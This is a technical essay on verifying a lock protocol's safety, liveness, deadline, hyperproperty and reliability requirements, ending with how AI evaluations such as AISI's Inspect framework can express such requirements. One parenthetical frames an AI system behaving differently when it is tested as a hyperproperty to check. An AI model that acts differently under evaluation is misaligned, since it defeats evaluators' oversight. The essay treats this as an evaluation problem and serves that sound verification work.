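Weak fairness is enough here, because no other client can overtake B and make Grant(B) impossible again. The customer's sixth requirement, a safety property, has made the liveness property easier to guarantee. The proof also shows that, with n clients, at most n − 1 of them go before B, a bound that R2 doesn't require.

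Engineers may also want to prove liveness for a small model and transfer the result to a detailed one. The simulation relation that allowed this for R1 is not enough for R2, because it matches steps one at a time and does not account for fairness. Correnson, Kuhn and Finkbeiner (2026) illustrate the problem with two small automata that accept only endless runs that visit marked states infinitely often. The two automata can match each other's every step, but one accepts an endless run that the other rejects.

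The simplest repair is to require that whenever the detailed model is in a marked state, the abstract one is too. This is sound but strict, since the abstract model may reach its marked state a few steps later. Existing versions allow some delay, and Correnson and colleagues add two that allow more. These are for systems that, like the lock, rely on fairness assumptions and must also meet liveness requirements. They checked in the proof assistant Rocq that both versions are sound. They demonstrate the method on selected examples, so how much work it saves on a large system is still unknown.

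### "Eventually" or by a deadline

Some engineers would drop R2 and keep only R3, which requires the lock to grant each request within 50 milliseconds, because a lock that grants a request after a thousand years satisfies R2 but is useless. A deadline also makes the requirement easier to test. If 50 milliseconds pass without a grant, the run has violated R3 and nothing later in the run can undo that, so R3 is a safety property. A test can show whether the lock met the deadline for a single request. But R3 covers every request, so a finite run can refute it but never confirm it.

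However, R3 is stricter than R2, so some locks meet R2 but not R3. Under strong fairness, B always gets the lock eventually, but A may overtake it any number of times first, so no deadline is guaranteed. Replacing R2 with R3 rejects such locks. It also makes the result depend on the machine, because the same program may meet the deadline on a fast computer and miss it on a slow one. If the deadline is there only to make testing possible, the engineer has the same problem as the tester who had to decide how long to wait before recording silence.

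Those who defend "eventually" can add that checking it exposes design errors with little effort. A lock that never grants a request won't grant it within 50 milliseconds either, and the loop in which A keeps overtaking B shows why. A missed deadline in a test, by contrast, may only mean that the computer was busy.

A limit on overtaking, such as "A overtakes B at most ten times while B waits", cannot replace R2 or R3, because a lock that stops granting requests altogether still satisfies it. Checking the limit does take only a counter and no clock, and a log of requests and grants can show a violation.

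A customer who needs an answer within 50 milliseconds has to ask for R3. R2 is still worth keeping, because engineers can check it on the model before anyone knows how long a step takes. They can check R3 only after adding a clock to the model.

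## Whether simulation and model checking can establish a timing bound

One late grant is enough to refute R3, the lock's 50-millisecond deadline. Late grants may be so rare that a tester never sees one, so R3 remains unconfirmed however many runs meet the deadline.

Suppose nobody holds the lock and A sends a request. The request travels to the lock server, the server handles it, and the answer travels back. Each of these three stages independently takes 20 ms with probability 1/1000 and 8 ms otherwise.

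| Slow stages | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 ms | 99.7% |
| one | 36 ms | 0.3% |
| two | 48 ms | 3 in a million |
| three | 60 ms | 1 in a billion |

Only the last case breaks R3, and a million simulated runs have about a 0.1% chance of including it. About three of those runs will take 48 ms, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the lock always meets its deadline with at least 2 ms to spare. The tester would need three billion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a late request.

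Whether a one-in-a-billion delay matters depends on how often the lock is used. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) mention that the storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, a delay that affects one request in a billion would occur about every fifteen minutes.

The figure also depends on the stages being independent. If a busy moment slows all three at once, the probability of a late request could be as high as 1/1000, and an ordinary test would soon find a late request. A simulation cannot show whether the stages are independent, because it draws the delays according to the modeller's assumptions.

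Once the lock's model includes clocks, a model checker can check all eight combinations of fast and slow stages, so finding the one that takes 60 ms doesn't depend on chance.

### Adding clocks

Rajeev Alur and David Dill published the standard theory in 1994. A timed automaton is a model with finitely many states and steps plus a few clocks, which all run at the same speed. A step can reset a clock to zero, and a guard can compare a clock with a constant. For A's request, two clocks are enough. Clock x measures the current stage and y measures the whole wait:

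```
Ask(A)     when a = idle                             a becomes waiting, stage becomes 1, x and y become 0
Arrive     when stage = 1 and (x = 8 or x = 20)      stage becomes 2, x becomes 0
Handle     when stage = 2 and (x = 8 or x = 20)      stage becomes 3, x becomes 0
Grant(A)   when stage = 3 and (x = 8 or x = 20)      a becomes holding, stage becomes 0

Limit      x ≤ 20 while a = waiting
```

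The limit is necessary because a guard permits a step but doesn't force it. Without the limit, a stage could last forever, and R3 would fail for a reason unrelated to the lock. R3 for client A is now □(a = waiting ⇒ y ≤ 50), and a tool can search for a run that violates it.

Clocks take any real value, so this model has infinitely many states and a tool cannot list them. Alur and Dill's solution was to group clock values that no guard can ever tell apart. Two sets of values belong to the same group if

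1. each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or is above the largest constant that the model compares it with,
2. the same clocks are exactly at a whole number, and
3. the clocks will reach their next whole numbers in the same order.

For example, suppose that two clients each have a clock, and the clocks started at different moments. Readings of 3.2 and 17.6 belong in the same group as 3.4 and 17.9, because in both cases the second clock will reach a whole number first. Readings of 3.7 and 17.6 belong in a different group, because the first clock will reach 4 before the second reaches 18, and that may decide which client's step comes first.

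The number of groups is finite. With n clocks, whose largest constants are c₁ to cₙ, there are at most

n! × 2ⁿ × (2c₁ + 2) × … × (2cₙ + 2)

groups for each state of the rest of the model. For x and y, with constants of 20 and 50, that gives 34,272. The tool can therefore search the groups as it would search ordinary states, and the question of whether the model meets its deadline is decidable, which means that some procedure always ends with the right answer. It may not end soon. For ten clients with two clocks each, the formula gives more than 10⁶⁰. Tools such as UPPAAL merge groups and usually need far fewer, but timing still makes state explosion worse.

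### Quantities that are not clocks

The grouping depends on the clocks being simple. Hybrid systems combine steps with quantities that change continuously in other ways, such as an aircraft's altitude or a boiler's temperature. For hybrid systems in general, no procedure can always determine whether a bad state is reachable.

Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in 1995 that the question becomes undecidable when a timed automaton is given even one stopwatch, a clock that can be paused and resumed. A model of the lock might need a stopwatch if the operating system can interrupt the lock server, because the clock that measures the server's time on a request would have to pause during each interruption.

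A tool may still be able to determine whether a particular model meets its deadline, even though the general problem is undecidable. Engineers often replace the exact model with a simpler one that allows all the same runs and more, for example by letting the interrupted work take any time between two limits. If the simpler model always meets the deadline, so does the original, but if it misses, the late run may be one that the original could never perform.

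### Meeting a deadline by stopping time

Suppose an engineer adds R3 to the model as a second limit, y ≤ 50 while a = waiting, so that the lock operates on time. The tool now reports that R3 holds.

The lock is no faster than before. In a run where the first two stages take 20 ms each and the third doesn't finish after 8 ms, x is at 10 when y reaches 50. Grant(A) can't happen until x reaches 20, but the new limit prevents any more time from passing, so the model is stuck and y never exceeds 50. The fairness assumption hid the lock's deadlock in a similar way. In both cases, the engineer wrote down what the system ought to do, and the tool discarded the runs in which it didn't.

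Time can also fail to advance while the model keeps taking steps. If clients may resend a request with no minimum gap, the model allows a run with infinitely many resends before the 50th millisecond, each after half the remaining time. Such runs are harmless as long as time can advance in other runs, but a model in which every continuation behaves this way would pass a check of any deadline. UPPAAL's built-in deadlock check finds the stuck state in the first example. To rule out the second problem, the engineer has to check separately that another millisecond can always pass.

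### Two kinds of answer from one tool

In *Formal Analysis of the Contract Automata Runtime Environment with UPPAAL*, Basile (2026) analyzed CARE, a 770-line program that lets an orchestrator coordinate several services over network connections. Basile used UPPAAL both for exhaustive search and for statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from random simulations.

An early version of this model also got the timing of steps wrong, because it required a message to go out before anything else could happen. If the receiver's buffer was full, the receiver could not empty it, so the model deadlocked where the real program would have waited. The model checker found the deadlock through a run of hundreds of steps. Basile then gave each read and write a random delay with no upper limit. That allowed a service to wait forever, so he gave each service a clock that raises a timeout if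 no message passes for a set time, as the real connections do.

| | Exhaustive search | Statistical model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 4 or 5 | 10 |
| Effort | up to 426 million states, 13 GB of memory and 40 minutes | a few seconds on a laptop |
| Typical result | once the orchestrator starts to stop, everything stops or a timeout occurs | a timeout within 500 time units has a probability below 1%, with 95% confidence |

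The exhaustive result includes the words "or a timeout occurs" because the search ignores probabilities. A delay without an upper limit can always be long enough to cause a timeout, so no search could rule one out. Only the statistical method could say that timeouts are rare. It also copes with larger systems, since the number of runs depends on the precision wanted and not on the size of the model. For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − α, the number is at most

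(ln 2 − ln α) / 2ε²,

rounded up. With ε = 0.005 and α = 0.05, as in most of these checks, that is 73,778 runs, and UPPAAL usually stops earlier. The exhaustive search, by contrast, ran out of memory with five services once each buffer had room for four messages instead of three.

But a result of "below 1%" falls far short of establishing R3. The three-stage lock would get the same result, and so would a lock that was late a thousand times as often. The estimate also depends on the delays assumed in the model. With an average delay of a fifth of a time unit and a timeout of 15, the probability of a timeout was below 1%. With an average delay of a quarter, it was between 4.3% and 5.3%. Basile chose the first setting partly because it made timeouts rare, which he considered realistic, and he says that these values are for the model only. To find out how often CARE itself times out, an engineer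 would have to measure the delays on a real network.

### Where the numbers come from

Somebody also has to supply the 8 and the 20 for the lock. One way is to time the program over many runs, take the longest time and add a margin. In the three-stage example, the longest of a million measurements would probably be 48 ms. Adding a 20% margin gives 57.6 ms, still less than the true worst case of 60 ms.

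The alternative is to analyse the program and the processor it runs on. An analysis tool works out how often each loop can repeat and how long each instruction can take, given what may be in the processor's cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data). It then computes how long the slowest path through the program takes. If the tool's model of the processor is right, the result is an upper bound on the running time, called a worst-case execution time. This bound may be well above the longest time the program ever takes, because the tool has to assume the slowest case wherever it cannot determine what the cache holds. An engineer may therefore reject a lock that would always have met its deadline.

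Simplifying the analysis by assuming that every instruction takes its longest time can give a bound that is too low. Thomas Lundqvist and Per Stenström described such timing anomalies in 1999, for processors that choose the order of instructions as they run. In a small example, instruction P starts at cycle 0 and fetches some data, which takes 1 cycle if the data are in the cache and 4 if they are not. Q needs P's result and takes 5 cycles. R becomes ready at cycle 2 and takes 3. Q and R need the same unit, which runs whichever is ready first. S needs R's result and takes 8 cycles. If P takes 1 cycle, R has to wait for Q and the sequence finishes at cycle 17, but if P takes 4, R runs first and the sequence finishes at cycle 13.

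| | Data in the cache | Data not in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Q | 1 to 6 | 5 to 10 |
| R | 6 to 9 | 2 to 5 |
| S | 9 to 17 | 5 to 13 |
| All finished | 17 | 13 |

When the data are in the cache, P finishes early, so Q starts first. Q then delays R, and R delays S, so the faster fetch makes the whole run four cycles longer. An analysis that assumed the slow fetch would have given 13 cycles. Unless someone has shown that the processor has no such anomalies, a sound analysis has to follow both possibilities at every such point, and the number of combinations multiplies.

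The same can happen above the level of instructions. In the lock's model, three slow stages are the worst case because the times add up. If a slow stage could change the order in which requests reach the next stage, the worst case might include a fast stage.

### Deadlines for an aircraft

Some deadlines concern a machine's movement and not its computer. ROSACE is a public test case for flight control, in which an autopilot manages an airliner's altitude, vertical speed and airspeed. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, examined what faulty sensors do to its deadlines. When the autopilot commands a climb of 2.5 metres a second,

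- the vertical speed must come within 5% of that value in at most 10 seconds and stay there (settling time), and
- it must go from 10% to 90% of the change in at most 6 seconds (rise time).

Two further requirements limit how far the speed may overshoot the target and how far it may be off once it has settled.

They compared two ways of checking these requirements. In the first, engineers simulate the aircraft and monitor the recorded runs. In the second, a model checker selects the combinations of faults, a simulator runs them, and monitors generated from temporal logic check the results. Both methods gave the same results for all four requirements in all 14 fault configurations reported for the basic controller.

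This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both methods evaluated simulated runs of the same aircraft model. To use the model checker, the team had to replace the flight dynamics with a linear approximation, which they used only to generate scenarios. The checker did not search every possible flight. If an engineer asks for every combination of up to two faults, the tool guarantees that none is missing. But the verdict on each combination depends on the simulated runs, and because sensor noise is random, another run with the same settings might have gone differently.

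One result shows a deadline being met for a doubtful reason. As the noise increased, the settling-time requirement failed first and the overshoot limit next, but the rise-time requirement passed at every noise level. Bozzano and colleagues explain that the noisy oscillations cross the 90% threshold early. The formula requires only that the speed reach 90% at some moment within the 6 seconds, so a speed that oscillates past the threshold satisfies it. Whoever wrote the requirement presumably wanted a prompt and smooth response.

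The study then gave the controller three sensors for each quantity and a voter that ignores a reading when it disagrees with the other two. With one faulty sensor in each group, all four requirements held, though the study reports this only for moderate noise and slow drift. The study didn't cover the execution time of the control software, which would need the analysis described above.

### Systems that stay slow after the cause has gone

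AWS has less use for bounds like R3. TLA+ can express a limit on response time, but Newcombe and colleagues consider such a requirement unrealistic for AWS because the underlying disks, operating systems and networks give no timing guarantees. AWS accepts short slow periods but treats prolonged ones as errors, and their 2015 paper lists these among the problems that formal specification is not good for.

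In their example, a server pauses for a moment, perhaps for garbage collection. Clients time out and resend their requests, which adds to the load, slows the server further and causes more timeouts. Every step of the program is correct, and the system isn't deadlocked because it keeps making progress, but customers can't use it. The team knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict this behavior.

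*Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems* (Brooker, 2022) lists questions that lie outside safety and liveness, such as what delays customers can expect and how a system behaves under overload. Brooker found simulation among the most useful ways to answer them, though its results tend to be sensitive to the modelling assumptions. He returned to the subject in *Fifteen Years of TLA+* (2024), where he listed failure probabilities and the distribution of delays among the things tools should cover next.

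By then, researchers were calling these events metastable failures. A trigger such as a burst of requests pushes a system into a bad state, where it stays after the trigger has gone. Brooker and Desai count these failures among the most important causes of outages in cloud systems. They report that AWS has increasingly turned to discrete-event simulation, in which a program jumps from one event to the next and draws the delays between them at random. Some of these simulations reuse existing TLA+ and P models, so engineers can estimate response times from the same specification they checked for safety. Brooker and Desai say the tools for this are still at an early stage.

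*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), by Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS, gives a small example. A server can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds tries again, up to three times. In one simulation, the arrival rate rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5, but the queue is still full ten minutes later.

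With 100 requests in the queue, a new one waits about 10 seconds, so its client times out and resends it. If every request timed out, clients would send each one up to four times, and the load could rise from 9.5 requests a second to 38. Limiting new requests to 8 a second for a while lets the queue drain quickly.

With the other settings fixed, the behavior appears only when the server receives between about 9 and 10.5 requests a second. Simulating every combination of settings would take too much computation, and a load test of a real service can take a day or more. Alvaro and colleagues therefore reduce the system to two numbers, the requests in the queue and those waiting to be retried, and compute how likely each is to rise or fall. This model was inaccurate until they adjusted its arrival rate and raised its timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54 to match the simulator, so its predictions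 depend on the simulator's accuracy.

Their model also shows why R2 does not help here. They prove that a full queue drains with probability one, so the system always recovers eventually. In one model with two servers, however, the system needs 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, to settle into its long-run behavior. The customer wants to know how long recovery takes, which involves both time and probability.

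Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, think that overload is a symptom of metastable failures rather than their cause. In their account, each component recovers on its own, but its recovery steps disturb another component, and these disturbances form a cycle. For example, a client resends requests because it is waiting for answers, and the server wastes capacity on requests it has already answered. They prove that if no such cycle exists, no metastable failure can occur, whatever the trigger. Where a cycle does exist, changing the order of work can prevent the failure, for instance by having the server handle new requests before repeated ones.

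Unlike AWS's simulations, a proof like this covers triggers that nobody thought to simulate. But someone must define, for each component, a measure of how far it is from a good state, and so far the method has been applied to models of three incidents. The proof also shows only whether the system eventually recovers. A run counts as a metastable failure if the system keeps returning to a bad state forever, so a design could pass and still take a week to recover.

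## Requirements that no single run can show to be broken

A single run can show a missed deadline, but it cannot show that either of the lock's two remaining requirements is broken. R4 requires that A's waiting time not depend on whether B has asked, so checking it means comparing runs. R5 requires the lock to lose fewer than one request in ten million, which can only be checked by counting losses over a great many requests.

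### Two lawful runs and one fault

A customer might want R4 for secrecy. If A and B belong to rival firms, and A waits longer whenever B is using the file, A's firm can learn how busy B is by timing A's requests.

Take a lock that serves clients in the order they ask and grants each request at the first tick of its clock when the lock is free. Here are two of its runs, with A asking at tick 3 in both:

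| Tick | First run, B idle (a, b) | Second run, B active (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle, idle | idle, idle |
| 1 | idle, idle | idle, waiting |
| 2 | idle, idle | idle, holding |
| 3 | waiting, idle | waiting, holding |
| 4 | holding, idle | waiting, holding |

Both runs meet R1, because the clients never hold the lock together, and R2, because A gets the lock in the second run as soon as B releases it. The fault appears only when the two runs are compared, because A asks at the same tick in both but gets the lock at tick 4 in only one. Giving A priority would not help, since B already holds the lock when A asks.

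No rule about single runs can express R4. Such a rule would amount to a list of allowed runs. A lock that always answers A after one tick meets R4, so the list must include the first run. A slow lock that always answers A after ten ticks also meets R4, so the list must include a run like the second, in which B keeps the lock until tick 13. But a lock that produces the first run when B is idle and the second when B is active breaks R4, even though both runs are on the list.

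Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements their name. They treat a system as the set T of all its runs. A property P is a set of runs, and the system meets it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, one for each system that the requirement allows, and the system meets it if T ∈ H. (A requirement that an AI system behave the same whether or not someone is testing it also has this form.)

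A program usually has only some of the runs that its model allows. If every run of the model meets a property, every run of the program does too, but a hyperproperty that holds for the model can fail for the program. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that the system allows, but it reveals the secret.

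The same can happen with the lock. Its original model lets any amount of time pass before a grant, so A can wait a long time whether B is active or idle. If a programmer builds the prompt lock above, long waits no longer occur when B is idle, so a long wait reveals that B is active. R4 would still hold after this change if it held for every pair of the model's runs, because the program's pairs are among them, but not if the model only made the same waits possible whether B was active or idle.

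### Fixed time slots

One fix is to give each client its own time slots, for example by alternating 10-millisecond slots between A and B. A client can get the lock only at the start of one of its own slots and must release it by the end of that slot, so A's wait depends only on when A requests the lock.

The slots make the lock slower. A waits up to 20 ms, and 10 ms on average, even when B makes no request and the earlier lock would have responded at once. If only one client is active, the lock is idle half the time. With n clients the longest wait is 10n ms, so a sixth client would break R3's limit of 50 ms. The slots also break the customer's requirement about order, since A's slot may come first even when B requests the lock first.

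The repair also needs an environment assumption. If the lock can't interrupt B, B must finish using the file before A's slot begins. If B is still using it then, the lock has to either let both clients hold the lock, which breaks R1, or make A wait, which breaks R4.

### Writing R4 with two run variables

Ordinary temporal logic describes one run at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, added variables that stand for whole runs. In their logic HyperLTL, ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π means "for some run π". Let "get" mean that A gets the lock at the current tick, and let "own" be what A itself does at that tick, which is to ask, to release the lock or to do neither. R4 becomes

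∀π ∀π′. (get_π ↔ get_π′) W (own_π ≠ own_π′)

The operator W, or "weak until", requires its left side to hold at every tick before its right side first becomes true, or forever if the right side never becomes true. So in any two runs, A must get the lock at the same ticks for as long as A has behaved the same in both. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) uses this pattern for systems that must look deterministic to an outside observer.

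A simpler formula looks right but isn't:

∀π ∀π′. □(own_π = own_π′) ⇒ □(get_π ↔ get_π′)

Suppose A always keeps the lock for two ticks. If A gets the lock earlier in one run than in the other, it also releases it earlier, so A's behavior differs between the runs and the condition on the left is false. The condition therefore excludes exactly the pairs of runs that show the fault, and the first-come-first-served lock satisfies the formula vacuously.

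### Checking two copies as one

To check R4, an engineer can use self-composition, which puts two copies of the model side by side, with variables a and b in one and a′ and b′ in the other, and has both take a step at each tick. A single run of the doubled model represents a pair of runs of the lock, as in the table above. The engineer adds a flag that goes up when A's behavior in the two copies first differs. R4 then becomes the requirement that, while the flag is down, A gets the lock in both copies or in neither. This is an ordinary safety property, so any model checker can search for a violation.

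The first-come-first-served lock has nine states, because it has to record which client asked first when both are waiting. The doubled model has at most 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 states. The squaring is a bigger problem for larger models. Two copies of *EPIC*'s smaller model could have 813 billion states, and searching them at the same speed could take more than six months, compared with 20 seconds for one copy.

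Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works whenever some fixed number k of finite runs is enough to expose any violation. The engineer combines k copies of the system and checks a safety property of the combination. Some hyperproperties have no such k. For example, suppose a system splits secrets into shares and outputs one share per run. Exposing a secret with k shares takes k runs, so if secrets can have any number of shares, no fixed number of copies is enough.

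Engineers can apply self-composition with tools they already have. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* proposes doing so with the TLA tools that companies use to check high-level designs.

### When another run has to exist

The formula for R4 is stricter than the requirement. Suppose the time-slot lock randomly gives A either the next slot or the one after, whatever B does. B has no influence on A's wait, but that wait can still differ between two runs, so the formula fails.

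Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, ran into the same difficulty with a conference system. A reviewer may see the reviews of the articles assigned to him, but must learn nothing about the others. They required that two runs with the same visible assignments and reviews lead to the same visible decisions, and tried three kinds of editor:

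| The editor's decision on an article | Same visible decisions? | Weaker requirement |
|---|---|---|
| the most favorable of its reviews | holds | holds |
| any one of its reviews | fails | holds |
| any review of any article | not reported | fails |

The second editor reveals nothing secret. Two runs differed because one article had two different reviews and the editor picked one in each run. The weaker requirement, generalized noninterference, accepts this. For any two runs it demands a third that combines the visible events of the first with the secret events of the second. For the lock, that would be a run in which A sees what it saw in the first and B does what it did in the second. The third editor breaks even this requirement, because the decision can depend on reviews that the reviewer must not learn about. (All these results cover at most three reviewers and three articles.)

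Two copies of the model are no longer enough. A pair of runs is a violation only if the third run does not exist, and a tool has to rule out every candidate. Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, describes the usual procedure for a requirement of the form ∀π ∃π′:

1. Build an automaton that accepts every run π for which a suitable π′ exists.
2. Build its complement, which accepts every run without a partner.
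3. Check whether the system can produce any run that the complement accepts.

The complement can be exponentially larger than the automaton, and each further switch between "for every" and "there exists" requires another complement. A small test program with a three-bit PIN has 9,342 states when a tool lists them all. Pacheco's tool needs only 731, because it doesn't list separate states for values that never change or can change freely. Bounded tools don't list every state and often find violations sooner, but they can't in general show that the requirement holds.

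A proof can avoid the search, but someone has to construct the proof. *Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) gives proof rules for such requirements on programs that use pointers and allocate memory as they run.

Generalized noninterference also doesn't account for how likely a run is. If A waits long in 99% of runs with B active and in 1% of runs with B idle, long and short waits are both possible whether or not B is active, so the lock can pass. A could still guess from a long wait that B is active, and would usually be right.

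### Comparing logs

Two logs from a running lock can show that it breaks R4. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that no number of logs can confirm that it meets R4, because the next log might differ from an earlier one. Logs also cannot confirm any other requirement whose only quantifier over runs is "for every run", unless the requirement is trivially true.

The hard part is getting two logs in which A behaved the same and B behaved differently. A monitor may also have to compare each new log with all the earlier ones, which means 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 logs. Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce the work by discarding logs that add no new constraints on later ones. For instance, if every run must have the same output, the monitor needs to keep only the first log.

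Once a requirement also says "there exists a run", logs usually can't refute it either. A missing partner may turn up in the next log, and the log after that may lack a partner of its own. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, made this precise for requirements of the form ∀π ∃π′. □F, where F compares the current states of the two runs. Such a requirement is not monitorable exactly when

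- F fails for some state compared with itself, and
- every state has some state that matches it under F.

Without the first condition, every run could be its own partner. Without the second, a single log containing a state that nothing matches would refute the requirement.

An engineer can get a verdict by fixing the number of runs in advance, but that verdict applies only to those runs, not to the system. Stucki and colleagues instead design the monitor to use knowledge of the program to check whether a missing partner run could exist. The monitor may still return "unknown".

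In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) have the monitor construct the runs it needs for comparison. In one experiment, a robot crosses a grid of 100 cells to a secret target. An observer sees only which area of the grid the robot is in, and must learn nothing about the target. A monitor that only watched runs sometimes needed hundreds of them to find a leak, and it never found one when the route listed more than nine areas. A monitor that also sampled runs with the same route through the areas typically found the leak after one or two observed runs.

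An engineer could do this with the lock by replaying A's recorded requests on a second copy while B stays silent. The replay has to be a run the real lock could produce. If the second copy runs on a faster machine, a shorter wait for A isn't evidence that B's requests affect A's wait.

### How many clean requests R5 needs

Strictly speaking, no set of logs can refute R5. Clarkson and Schneider make this point about a limit on the mean response time over all runs. However slow the observed runs are, the system may have enough quick runs to bring the mean within the limit. Likewise, a lock that loses one of its first ten requests may handle the next hundred million without a loss. The evidence for or against R5 is therefore statistical.

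Suppose the lock loses each request with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n clean requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the tester needs about 30 million clean requests. At 100 requests a second, that takes about three and a half days, so an ordinary test can check R5.

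A lock that meets R5 can easily fail this test, though. One that loses a request in every 20 million, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 30 million requests without a loss. To pass 95% of the time, a lock would need a loss rate nearly sixty times lower than R5 permits. A tester who allows one loss needs about 47 million requests to support the same limit.

Assuming that requests are independent can also hide a fault. If the lock loses requests only when a backup server takes over, and this happens once a month, a test of three and a half days will probably include no takeover. The thirty million requests would then amount to a single long trial of the lock without a takeover. Changing the program causes a similar problem, because the earlier clean requests are evidence about the old version.

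### One failure in a billion hours

For civil aircraft, the usual target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take about 34 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two ways around it. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict how reliable a program will be after each fix from the times between past failures, but reaching such low failure rates still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and choose the output by vote.

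Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is better than the target of once in a billion. If one in a thousand of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Ruling out that rate of coinciding failures by testing takes as long as testing the whole system. Independence was already in doubt, because in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

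Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by a different route. They asked what someone should believe after t hours without a failure. For a person who starts with no preference among failure rates, the probability of another s hours without a failure is

t / (t + s)

When s = t, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand. That is far too little evidence for a claim about a billion hours.

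### What other evidence assumes

Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes no prior knowledge, but engineers usually have some. Suppose that, after proofs and reviews, an engineer is 90% sure that the lock never loses a request, and thinks that otherwise it loses one in a million. Three million requests without a loss would reduce the doubt from 10% to about 0.6%, with a tenth of the testing that the rule of three requires. But if a faulty lock would lose only one request in five million, which still breaks R5, the same test would leave a doubt of almost 6%. The result therefore depends on a guess about how often a faulty lock fails. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but did not think any combination of evidence available to them reached the aircraft target.

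Testers can also try to make failures more frequent. On a real system they might overload the lock or cut network connections, which assumes that it fails for the same reasons in ordinary use. In a simulation they can change the probabilities and correct for the change afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. The lock with three stages missed its deadline only when all three were slow, each with probability 1/1000. If the simulation makes each stage slow half the time, one run in eight is late. Each late run then counts as only (0.001 / 0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹ of a run, and

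1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹,

which is the right answer. A thousand runs estimate it with a typical error of about 8%, where ordinary simulation would need billions. The correction uses the assumed probabilities, however, including the assumption that the stages are independent.

In probabilistic model checking, the engineer assigns a probability to each step, and the tool calculates the probability of reaching a bad state by solving equations instead of sampling. Suppose the network loses one message in a thousand and the client resends a lost request. With one resend, the lock loses a request with probability 10⁻⁶, which breaks R5, but a second resend lowers this to 10⁻⁹, which meets it. The engineer can measure the network's loss rate with a few thousand messages and then multiply to get these probabilities, but this assumes that the losses are independent. A cable unplugged for a minute would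 lose the original request and both resends. The calculation also leaves out every fault not in the model, such as a programming error that drops one of two requests arriving in the same microsecond.

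## Which requirements on AI systems current evaluations can express

Evaluating an AI system is more like testing the finished lock than searching the lock's model, because evaluators give the system tasks, record what it does and score the records. Requirements on AI systems come in the same forms as R1 to R5, and what an evaluation can show depends largely on the requirement's form.

### What an evaluation consists of

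The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, develops Inspect, a widely used open-source framework for evaluations, together with Meridian Labs. According to AISI's *Tasks*, part of the framework's documentation, an evaluation needs at least a dataset, a solver and a scorer. A typical one works like this:

1. The dataset supplies samples, such as questions, or instructions to find a hidden password on a computer.
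2. The solver gives each sample to the model. It may call the model once or run it as an agent, in a loop where the model uses tools, sees the results and continues.
3. The scorer turns the record of the run into a mark. It may compare texts, inspect the computer the agent worked on, or ask another language model, called a grader.
4. A metric combines the marks, usually into an average.

A scorer that marks runs right or wrong does almost the same job as a monitor for a property. But a monitor can return "undecided" when a run stops too early, while a scorer usually has to return a mark. Inspect has a third outcome, "unscored", but AISI's *Scoring Policy* reserves it for failed measurements, such as when the program can't read the grader's answer.

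The average excludes unscored runs. AISI's example has four runs: one with a correct answer, one with an incorrect answer, one where the scorer crashed and one where the grade was unreadable. Only the first two count, so the accuracy is 50%. If the crash had happened while the model was working, and the evaluator had chosen to score unfinished runs, that run could have counted as incorrect and lowered the accuracy to 33%.

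### What takes only a little extra code

AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes several alternatives to the plain average.

| Question | Usual result | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent succeed every time? | average over repeated attempts | probability that all k attempts succeed |
| How common could a behavior be if no run showed it? | 0%, with a standard error of 0 | Wilson interval, which for 1,000 runs extends to about 0.4% |
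| Does a detail in the prompt change the answer? | one average over all prompts | custom metric that compares pairs |

If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, independently, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.999%, but the probability that all five succeed is 59%. The first probability is relevant to whether a model can do something dangerous at all, and the second to whether people can rely on it.

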